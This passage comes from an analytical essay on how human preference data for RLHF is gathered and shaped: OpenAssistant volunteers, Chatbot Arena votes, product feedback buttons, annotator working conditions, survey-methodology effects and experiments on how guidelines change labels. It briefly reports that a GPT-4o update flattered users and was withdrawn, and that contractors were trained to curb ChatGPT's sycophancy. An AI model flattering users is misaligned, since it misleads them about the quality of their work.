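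The resulting branching conversations contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Of the 66,497 conversations, 10,968 were complete and 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery.

The organisers wanted three rankings for each set of replies and merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method compares replies two at a time, accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A and B to C, and two prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. That order doesn't record the third volunteer's preference for B over A.

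OpenAssistant's detailed guidelines told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise replies that lacked necessary warnings, and not rank replies by length or "personal beliefs". A reply that admitted ignorance should rank above a false one but below a correct one. These guidelines are much closer to InstructGPT's instructions than to PRISM's, although PRISM paid its participants and OpenAssistant didn't. Pay and guidelines can therefore vary separately, so if unpaid people without guidelines choose differently from paid people with them, the difference could come from the pay, the guidelines or both.

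OpenAssistant also did little to solve the problem of people judging replies to questions they hadn't asked. Three people ranked each set of replies, so at least two of them had not written the prompt.

Volunteers earned points, levels and leaderboard places instead of pay. Writing an assistant reply earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. The writer could later gain or lose points depending on what other volunteers thought of the reply, which gave writers a reason to please other volunteers rather than a boss. Volunteers could report messages, and moderators could delete them. A "Trollboard" ranked people by the reports and negative votes against them, which helped a small number of moderators find troublemakers.

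In a survey of 270 contributors, more than 95% were glad to have taken part. About 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. It was the first community project for 111 of them. Only about 2% of the volunteers responded, and the organisers announced the survey on the project's Discord channel, where enthusiasts were more likely to see it. The answers therefore help explain why committed members stayed but not why others left.

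Kilcher and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT. They suspected that this was partly because their volunteers mostly ranked answers written by people, whereas InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers from the model that OpenAI was training.

### Voting on Arena

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and decide for themselves what makes one answer better than another. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site picks two anonymous models to answer the visitor's prompt. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names prevents people from voting on a model's reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Visitors can also choose two models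 by name, but those votes don't count toward the public ranking.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they used comparisons because they couldn't expect a large crowd to apply one grading scale consistently. They didn't suggest prompts, partly because they thought people would be more eager to take part if they could ask whatever they liked.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores each model instead of each answer. In one sample of votes, GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of its contests against a small version of Llama 2 and 76.3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a model beats another with probability p, its score is higher by log(p / (1 − p)), so GPT-4 Turbo is 1.46 above Llama 2 and 1.17 above GPT-3.5 Turbo. That puts GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.29 above Llama 2, and the formula predicts that it would win 57% of contests between the two, even without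 any votes comparing them directly.

The real calculation fits all the models' scores at once. Arena's researchers developed a way to collect more votes on pairs whose order was uncertain, then gave each of those votes less weight so that the extra voting wouldn't distort the scores.

Arena's visitors get free access to models instead of pay. In early 2024 the site offered more than 50 models. Visitors may also be curious about unreleased models, which Arena lets them try under codenames. Developers can test several variants this way, and the public ranking omits any variant they decide not to release.

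Most Arena users seem to vote only occasionally. By January 2024, 90,051 people had cast 243,329 votes, an average of fewer than three each, compared with thousands for each of Anthropic's regular annotators. Few Arena users can have become tired or set in their habits from voting there, although some may have voted very often.

Arena has since become a large business. It began in 2023 as a university research project and had collected more than three million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its founders incorporated it in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a $3.1 billion valuation, from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

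Arena is still free for individuals and claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on its funding. Since September 2025, the company has also sold AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the company shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models, so a vote can help train a model as well as rank it.

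Other projects have copied the design. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data analysis and describes a predecessor, Copilot Arena, that offers programmers pairs of code completions inside their usual coding tools. Programmers don't have to visit a voting site or think up a question to test the models.

### Feedback inside a product

Commercial products collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and, less often, by asking users to choose between two answers. Lambert writes that some developers may train future models on these judgements, while others may use them only to compare versions.

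A thumbs up rates only one answer, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. Developers can still use it with a method such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad.

Users give feedback mainly to get their own tasks done. On Midjourney, they choose a picture as a step towards getting the one they want. A thumbs up brings the user no immediate benefit, so people who click it are presumably pleased or hoping to improve the product, and those who click thumbs down may simply be annoyed. Nobody supervises this feedback, but if a chatbot shows two answers and the conversation continues from the chosen one, a careless choice slightly inconveniences the user, which gives them some reason to read both answers.

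Even an attentive user may have little basis for choosing between two answers. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a choice between them would reveal little about what the user valued. Knowing one's own question isn't always an advantage either. Schulman's worry about having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers applies to users too. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

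### Who chooses to take part

Volunteers choose themselves, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. In OpenAssistant's survey, 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. A small number of very active people supplied much of the project's data. Spanish was unusually common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. On Arena, 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English.

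LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran Arena, replied that an open site would "attract users that accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users". But in a paper from the same month, Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models. LMSYS was expressing a hope about the future, which has become more plausible as the site has grown. LMArena reported in January 2026 that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year. But growth doesn't necessarily make a crowd representative, and PRISM's rankings had depended on who took part.

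Kilcher and colleagues accepted that their dataset would reflect its contributors' values and interests. They suggested giving volunteers less freedom over topics, for example by starting conversations from random Wikipedia pages. That might broaden the subjects, but the same people would still judge the answers.

Consumer feedback comes from the people a product serves, so it has the best claim to represent them, though the few who give feedback may differ from the rest. Paid annotators aren't a random sample of users either, but a developer can choose whom to hire, as PRISM did, while an open site depends on whoever volunteers.

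### Who answers for a careless vote

A vendor can retrain or dismiss a paid annotator who judges carelessly, but an anonymous visitor has no job to lose and may be joking or trying to help a favourite model. Arena's researchers responded with a statistical test that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose pattern is too unusual. They tried it on 25 people whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one ordinary user. The test could also flag a sincere person with unusual taste, much as a gold question can.

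Chiang and colleagues also had graduate students check a sample of the votes. The students judged the same answers without knowing which models had written them, spending three to five minutes on each pair and looking up facts. They agreed with the visitors between 73% and 83% of the time, and with one another 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues took this as support for the votes' quality, and attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is a real weakness in the case for having people judge answers to their own questions, because they know what they wanted but often ask because they don't know the answer.

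OpenAssistant relied on volunteers to moderate one another's contributions. An automatic toxicity detector gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that stayed. The moderators and volunteers were evidently removing some of the right messages, but these scores don't measure how carefully people ranked the remaining ones.

A better reply is that outsiders can inspect public data. OpenAssistant released its messages, labels and rankings, so anyone who distrusts some of them can filter them out. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promises to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025, along with the models' identities, so that others can reproduce the result. It says only that it may release some of the prompts and answers. Outsiders can therefore check how the ranking was calculated, but for many votes they can't see the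 answers the visitor was judging. Consumer feedback is usually even less open. Kirstain and colleagues built their app because the companies that could collect such choices on a large scale generally kept them private.

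## The case that the workplace and the questionnaire shape the label

Two groups of researchers doubt that a label simply reveals what somebody prefers, as people tend to assume when they argue about whether to ask paid annotators, volunteers or users. Labour researchers, who visit annotation companies and interview their workers, argue that clients and managers settle much of a label's meaning before the annotator sees the item. Survey methodologists, who study how people answer questions, argue that the wording, order and response options help produce the answer.

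### From the client to the stored label

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two companies that labelled images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed around 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum wage, then worth $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used around 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture. The researchers spent several weeks watching projects and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers elsewhere and staff of a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

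Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended the work to three online platforms operating in Venezuela. ("Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates.) They analysed 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews and signed up to do tasks themselves. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both quote the same Bulgarian manager in the same words and appear to cover the same Buenos Aires company.

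In these studies, the client first decides which distinctions annotators can record. On one platform, workers had to sort faces into racial groups such as "African American" and "Latinx or Hispanic", a scheme that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. A client with street images forgot to include a label for people lying on benches and had to add it later. Similarly, if an RLHF client asks only which answer is more helpful, annotators can't record that the other one is more honest.

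The guidelines then settle doubtful cases. Gonzalo, a worker who labelled hate speech, told Miceli and Posada that the client wouldn't count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark his work wrong if he did. He said a Latino would interpret it differently. Under other guidelines, people rating search results had to consider only the dominant meaning of an ambiguous query, which may differ between Caracas and California. If everyone follows such a rule, the labels all agree and the dataset doesn't show what the workers thought.

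Managers pass on the guidelines and remove remaining differences of interpretation. In Buenos Aires, teams held "criteria alignment" meetings, where a quality analyst wanted to see that everyone thought the same way. High inter-annotator agreement after such a meeting is partly a result of the meeting. Platform workers rarely had briefings, but the interfaces of all three platforms prevented them from changing the labels or suggesting new ones.

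Annotators may try to guess what the client wants. A prospective client once gave the Buenos Aires team unusual freedom by sending video of a petrol station and asking them to invent their own categories for the vehicles. Some of them worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what it would value most. Annotators who receive few rules, like those Anthropic let interpret helpfulness and harm for themselves, may also try to work out what the rules would have been. But the Buenos Aires team was competing for a contract, so it had a stronger reason than most annotators to please the client.

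Reviewers can then change the label, so the stored label may be one that the annotator never chose. In Buenos Aires, reviewers confirmed or corrected the annotators' work and sent hard questions to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client, who made the final decision. One reviewer, Elisabeth, was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. People at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. A machine learning engineer at a German company told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

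On the Venezuelan platforms, software reviewed the work. It repeated items and treated a changed answer as spam, tested workers with gold questions, and compared their answers with the majority's. Workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly to help everyone match the majority and avoid losing accuracy points. Agreement among these workers therefore reflects both their coordination and their judgment.

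The workers had good reason to coordinate. They typically earned about $20 a week, when the Venezuelan minimum wage was, by their estimate, about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before that point lost the money.

Most of these tasks involved classifying images or short texts, but a few were closer to RLHF. On one platform, workers saw two lists of search suggestions and chose the better one, which is effectively a preference pair. Another set of instructions told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion", then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. A worker who believed both statements would have to guess which opinions counted as low quality.

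If annotators are meant to copy the developer's judgement, a role Coyne calls "extension", much of this chain is working as intended. The labour researchers' criticism applies when a developer collects labels this way and then presents them as evidence of what people prefer.

### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

The researchers finished their fieldwork before ChatGPT existed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a more recent study of data workers in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025), whose members work for Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with TechEquity, an advocacy group. A union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and the way this one recruited respondents may also have made conditions look worse. It tested the survey on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks, where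 people with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

The 160 respondents included writers and internet safety evaluators as well as people who rate models, so the figures don't describe preference annotators alone.

| Condition | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | A median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% waited at least three hours a week; 30% received pay when there were no tasks |
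| Training | 26% received no pay for it, rising to 56% of independent contractors |
| Qualifying tests | 53% received no pay for taking them |
| Time limits | 69% had target times for tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work |
| Performance metrics | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced it, and 88% of those received no pay meanwhile |

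About 46% of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That means a lot of labels come from people who felt unprepared. The summary says 87% are "regularly" assigned such tasks, but this appears to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% who said it happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month.

The 15 interviews suggest how these conditions might affect a label. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, workers who ran out of time were paid nothing for the task. A business specialist quoted in the same report said that a non-specialist had marked down their answer, and that managers preferred workers to raise their average by completing more tasks because appeals took too much work.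 These are individual accounts, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed workers, not vendors, so the report gives the managers' reasons only as workers understood them.

Several interviewees rated Google's products through vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. One checked facts all day and had five minutes for each task. Another recalled a manager telling workers at a meeting to "get your times down" or lose their jobs.

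The report also describes a change in Google's rating policy, which is different evidence from a worker's recollection. Raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, could previously pass it to someone else. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who would have passed along an answer about heart medication might now rate it for its clear writing. Unless the developer records the reason for the rating, nothing in the reward model's training data distinguishes it from a cardiologist's.

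Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, far above the survey's median wage, but Bianet describes their work as precarious too.

### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked internal OpenAI documents and real prompts from ChatGPT users, the most detailed recent evidence of what a leading developer asks its contractors to reward. Hundreds of contractors read these prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

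A contractor in this position judges a reply to someone else's question but may know something about that person. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. The summary could help a contractor work out what the user wanted, but two contractors might rate the same reply differently if only one of them saw it.

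The criteria can also require contractors to go against the user's wishes. If ChatGPT calls a weak business plan brilliant, the delighted user might click thumbs up, while a contractor who follows the criteria should mark the reply down. OpenAI had good reason to want this after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the contractor's rating records OpenAI's idea of a good reply, even though it comes from a real user's conversation and a human judge.

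The documents are evidence of what OpenAI asked for, but they don't establish what contractors would have chosen without the criteria or how often they followed them. Someone who works with the prompts also told Cox they doubted that users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. That impression of users has no bearing on the quality of the ratings.

The companies' replies were mainly about privacy. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice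 that people review some saved chats.

### A label as an answer to a question

Survey methodologists would expect some of the same problems even in a well-paid, well-run workplace. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT looks much like a web survey, with something to read and a set of permitted answers. Unlike survey respondents, who usually answer many different questions about themselves and then finish, annotators answer the same question about one item after another, often until they choose to stop. But preference data is closer to a survey than most labelling is, because it often aims to capture personal opinions.

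According to the standard account in survey research, people answer a question in four steps, and any of them can go wrong. Consider an annotator who has to choose between two letters of condolence:

1. Comprehension: the annotator decides what "better" means, perhaps kinder or perhaps better written.
2. Retrieval: they search their memory for something relevant, such as a letter they once received.
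3. Integration: they weigh what they remember against the two letters and form a view.
4. Mapping: they fit that view to the available buttons, which may not include "equally good" or "I don't know".

Answering a question carefully takes effort, and people often take shortcuts, such as settling for the first acceptable option. Survey researchers call this satisficing. People also tend not to read instructions, especially when they think they already understand the subject. That is a problem for developers who rely on long guidelines, because nearly everyone thinks they know what "helpful" means.

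Some survey respondents learn that a "yes" brings up further questions and start answering "no" to avoid them. An annotator who had to justify every strong preference in writing could similarly learn to call most pairs nearly equal.

Eckman and colleagues argue that opinion questions are especially sensitive to how they are asked, because people don't always have an opinion ready. They form one when asked, and the wording, the options and the previous question can all influence it. A mediocre model response may look good after a terrible one. An example in the guidelines may draw attention to one fault and away from others. Researchers have tested several of these effects on annotators, but the argument rests on decades of survey research.

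Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this to preference data. They argue that before asking how to combine annotators' preferences, developers should ask whether the responses are preferences at all. Some may be non-attitudes, answers that people give because the task requires one. Others may be constructed preferences, formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Others may be measurement artifacts, caused by a fault in the process such as a confusing screen or a failure to read. Only the rest are settled preferences, and some of those are weakly held.

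Annotators with real preferences and annotators with none can produce the same data. Suppose 75% of the choices between two answers favour A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Three-quarters of the annotators may prefer A. But the same figure would result if half preferred A and the rest had no opinion and picked at random. It would also result if nobody had an opinion, everyone clicked the answer on the left, and A appeared there three-quarters of the time. The reward model would learn the same gap in each case, though only the first group has the preferences that the gap implies.

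Ghafouri and colleagues would give little or no weight to the random choices and would redesign the screen that led people to click on the left. They suggest several signs of a genuine preference, including that it stays the same over time and when the wording changes. But two annotators can be perfectly consistent and still answer different questions, if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

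Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the general idea as an equation. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true value and the other terms are errors. β_j comes from the item, such as an ambiguous sentence. ρ_i comes from the annotator's lasting characteristics, such as a lack of medical knowledge. σ_ijt comes from the occasion, such as tiredness or a noisy room. If one annotator keeps changing their answer to the same item, the occasion is probably responsible, and if two annotators differ in the same way every time, the cause probably lies in the annotators. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues allow the true value itself to vary from person to person.

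Poor working conditions could enter this equation as tiredness or distraction. In a 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues list pay and working conditions, along with task design, among the influences on annotation. But the equation has no separate term for the labour researchers' main concern, which is that guidelines followed by every annotator can shift all their labels for an item together. This shift looks just like part of the item's true value. Comparing these annotators with one another would never reveal it, so researchers would have to give different guidelines to similar groups.

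### Did anyone's preference change?

One objection to both schools is that bad working conditions don't prove that annotators' preferences changed. An annotator paid $15 an hour with a five-minute limit may choose the same answer as they would at $150 an hour with a whole afternoon, particularly if the other answer is plainly wrong. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers about their jobs but didn't compare the workers' labels with anyone else's.

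The fieldwork has a similar weakness. Miceli and colleagues found that the client's labels mostly coincided with what annotators saw. In Sofia, the annotators sorted faces by age, sex and ethnicity and found it easy. The researchers' explanation is that people come to accept the categories of whoever is in charge as natural. A simpler explanation is that the annotators and the client agreed. The study can't rule this out, because nobody labelled the same faces without the client's categories.

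Buyers of labelled data told Miceli and Posada that companies with stable teams deliver better quality than cheaper platforms. If quality means doing what the client expects, as it did at the companies in these studies, this shows only that stable teams are better at meeting those expectations, not that better conditions improve labels.

Labour researchers have a good reply to part of the objection, because a label can change even if the annotator's preference doesn't. Gonzalo evidently still thought the sentence about Latinos was hateful. If he labelled it as the client wished, the dataset recorded the client's opinion as his. But interviews can't establish how often workers suppress their own views this way, and the frequency may be different for preference pairs, where annotators have more room for taste than when they outline a dent in a car.

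Ghafouri and colleagues, who are survey methodologists, concede that choosing between two actual answers can be easier than answering an abstract question about politics, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect the most trouble with contested judgements, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or harmful, and they leave open how much these problems affect trained models.

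An opinion that someone forms while answering may still be sensible. A person who has never thought about letters of condolence can read two carefully and have good reasons for preferring the second. The preference becomes suspect if the same person would have chosen the first under a slightly different heading or with a little less time. To test for this, researchers need to have similar people judge the same pairs under different conditions.

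## Do annotators follow the instructions or their own values?

The simplest condition to vary is the instruction. Changing it should change the labels if annotators follow it, but make little difference if they rely on their own values. Developers can't rely on their existing agreement rates instead, because a rate can be high even when annotators ignore the guidelines almost every time they dislike them.

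### What an agreement rate can hide

Annotators only have to choose between the guidelines and their own preference on conflict pairs, where the guidelines favour one answer and the annotator prefers the other. Call the share of pairs without a conflict s, and the share of conflict pairs on which annotators obey the guidelines c. If nobody makes mistakes, annotators agree with the developer on every pair without a conflict and on a share c of the rest:

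A = s + (1 − s)c

Suppose s is 0.70 and c is 0.25. Then A = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.775. The developer sees 77.5% agreement, even though the annotators went against the guidelines in three out of four conflicts. This agreement rate is slightly above the 75% that OpenAI looked for when it screened InstructGPT's annotators.

Rearranging the formula gives c = (A − s) / (1 − s), so a developer that knew s could calculate how often annotators obeyed. Developers usually don't know s, because annotators read the guidelines before anyone asks what they would have chosen without them. With the same A of 77.5%, annotators would have obeyed half the time if s were 0.55, and never if s were 0.775.

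Mistakes make agreement rates even harder to interpret. An annotator who always tries to follow the instructions but makes mistakes on 22.5% of pairs would also agree with the developer 77.5% of the time. A low agreement rate, such as the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and annotators, is therefore poor evidence that annotators were following their own values.

Agreement among annotators is even weaker evidence of how often they follow the instructions. Suppose two annotators have identical preferences and each obeys on a quarter of the conflict pairs, independently of the other. They give the same label on a conflict pair if both obey (0.25 × 0.25) or neither does (0.75 × 0.75), for a total of 62.5%. With s still at 0.70, they agree on 88.75% of all pairs. If each obeyed three-quarters of the time instead, the two products would swap and the agreement rate would be the same. The agreement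 rate of about 73% among InstructGPT's annotators has the same limitation.

### Changing the question

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply the guidelines. To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

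The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20 because one label was much more common than the other. The second group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Its agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15.

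People were assigned to the groups at random, so the detailed guidelines must have led some members of the second group to give labels that they wouldn't have given as personal opinions. The third group is a more useful warning for RLHF, because its members answered an official-sounding question and still disagreed as much as people who were reporting their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts split their members. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. A developer who asks for "the more harmless answer" and adds a one-sentence definition should probably expect annotators to do the same.

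The experiment measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they followed the guidelines, so in principle 20 people could have misread a rule in the same way. It also can't show what people did when they strongly objected to a guideline, because nobody in the second group reported a personal opinion. Earlier research that Röttger and colleagues cite found racial bias in hate-speech labels, which prompts aimed at the problem reduced but did not remove.

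Smaller changes to the question can also shift labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four rules: a dress code for offices and schools, a school meals policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Two groups of Mechanical Turk workers judged 2,000 images or comments for each rule, with 20 people from each group judging every item. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

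People who had read the rule found fewer violations than people who answered only factual questions. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals that people had found hard to agree on. Context didn't explain the gap, because a further group was told what the factual questions were for, such as checking that meals were "healthy and wholesome", and its labels still differed from those of people judging the rule directly.

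Some of the gap may arise because three questions allow more errors than one. If people wrongly answer "yes" to a question 5% of the time, an item that doesn't break the rule has a 14.3% chance of at least one wrong "yes" in three questions about features, compared with 5% for one direct question. But people who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. They marked the features after deciding whether the item broke the rule, so a few may have left a feature unmarked to stay consistent with a lenient decision. Balagopalan and colleagues instead attribute the gap to people judging violations as a whole, in a way that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule.

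Whichever explanation is right, "Does this answer contain financial advice?" and "Does this answer break the rule against financial advice?" may get different labels, even though in theory they should get the same one. A developer who breaks a policy into factual questions to limit the influence of annotators' values might end up with a stricter policy than annotators would have applied.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) studied whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the task, using 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 RLHF dataset. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged the replies' "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. Each student rated replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs. Two students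 judged each item.

Two students comparing the same pair of replies made the same choice (the first, the second or neither) 59% of the time, and one student judging the same pair in both formats made matching choices 60% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was somewhat higher within one student (kappa 0.50) than between students (0.40). The items students disagreed on in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed on in the other (correlation 0.2). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

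The study doesn't establish that conclusion, because no student did the same format twice, and ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the 40% that didn't match. The part of the study about annotators compared people with language models, so it can't show whether different groups of people would disagree. Still, the 60% match complicates any attempt to compare the guidelines with an annotator's own preference, because a preference has to be fairly stable before it can conflict with the guidelines.

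### When the guidelines favour both answers

The formula for A assumes that the guidelines always favour one answer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a set of principles fails to do so. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write rules for a chatbot. They applied the principles to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that records separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. For each principle separately, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer followed it better, or whether neither did.

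The pairs fall into three kinds. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different answers. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. In indifference, no principle favours either answer. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs.

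An annotator who chooses the aspirin has neither followed nor broken the instructions, because the principles leave open which of them matters more and the annotator has to judge. If the developer has an approved answer for such a pair, that answer reflects the developer's own weighing of the principles, and a gold question based on it tests whether annotators weigh them the same way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI settled some of these cases in advance with rules about which quality to put first, but annotators still had to decide what counted as "slightly" less truthful.

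Buyl and colleagues examined how Anthropic's annotators had weighed the principles by counting how often the human label agreed with each one when principles conflicted. They then gave each principle a weight, much as the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a score. Rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest, as one would expect from data about avoiding harm. No principle was favored in every conflict, so annotators seem to have weighed the cases individually instead of applying a fixed order.

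The order of priorities also depended on the question. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 25.6% of the pairs of principles were in opposite orders in people's general preferences and their judgements of helpfulness. Between general preferences and judgements of safety, 32.1% were. The margins of error are too wide to say which type of judgement was closer to general preferences. Both differences suggest that asking which answer is "better" isn't the same as asking which is "more helpful" or "safer", even when people are comparing the same answers.

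Even when the principles were in consensus and left annotators nothing to decide, human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's general preferences. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary and compare today's alignment process to a "kangaroo court".

This is too harsh on the annotators, who had never seen the 21 principles and so could hardly have disobeyed them. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if the other 20 don't favor either answer. And it was GPT-4o that decided which answer each principle favored. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it went against the consensus in under 1% of cases in Anthropic's data, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Since other capable models disagreed this often, some of the 28.9% probably reflects GPT-4o's peculiarities, and some must be ordinary error. The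 15–20% estimate for conflicts also depends on GPT-4o and the same list of principles, so a developer with different guidelines could get quite a different figure.

Razeghi (2026) makes the philosophical version of the argument in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, using hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. A general principle doesn't settle which features of a case matter or how much weight it should have against other principles, so applying it always takes further judgement. That judgement may come from the annotator, the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developer combines labels, and the final label doesn't record which. A dataset can therefore look as though it follows a set of principles even when people settled many of the cases on other grounds.

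Razeghi suggests that annotators who go against a clear consensus are misreading or ignoring the principles. This doesn't fit the annotators in these two datasets, who weren't shown the principles. The suggestion that annotators should record their reasons, as judges do, is more useful. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a practical way to do this, in which annotators report the guidelines they applied to each item along with its label. Most projects don't keep this information.

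### Teaching people a rule

Besides telling annotators what to do, a developer could train them until they do it reliably. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin and gaining 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, watched pairs of short routes and said which route in each pair they preferred.

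The researchers tried to steer annotators towards one of two rules. Under partial return, the better route is the one that has earned more points so far. Under regret, it is the one whose decisions were closer to the best possible. Suppose two vehicles each make three moves. One picks up two coins while driving away from the destination, and the other drives straight towards it. The first has −1 point and the second −3, so the first is better under partial return. But the second is better under regret, because the first now needs six more moves than the second to reach the destination and will finish four points behind if there are no more coins to collect.

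| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's figure under the rule | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained them, then switched to a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
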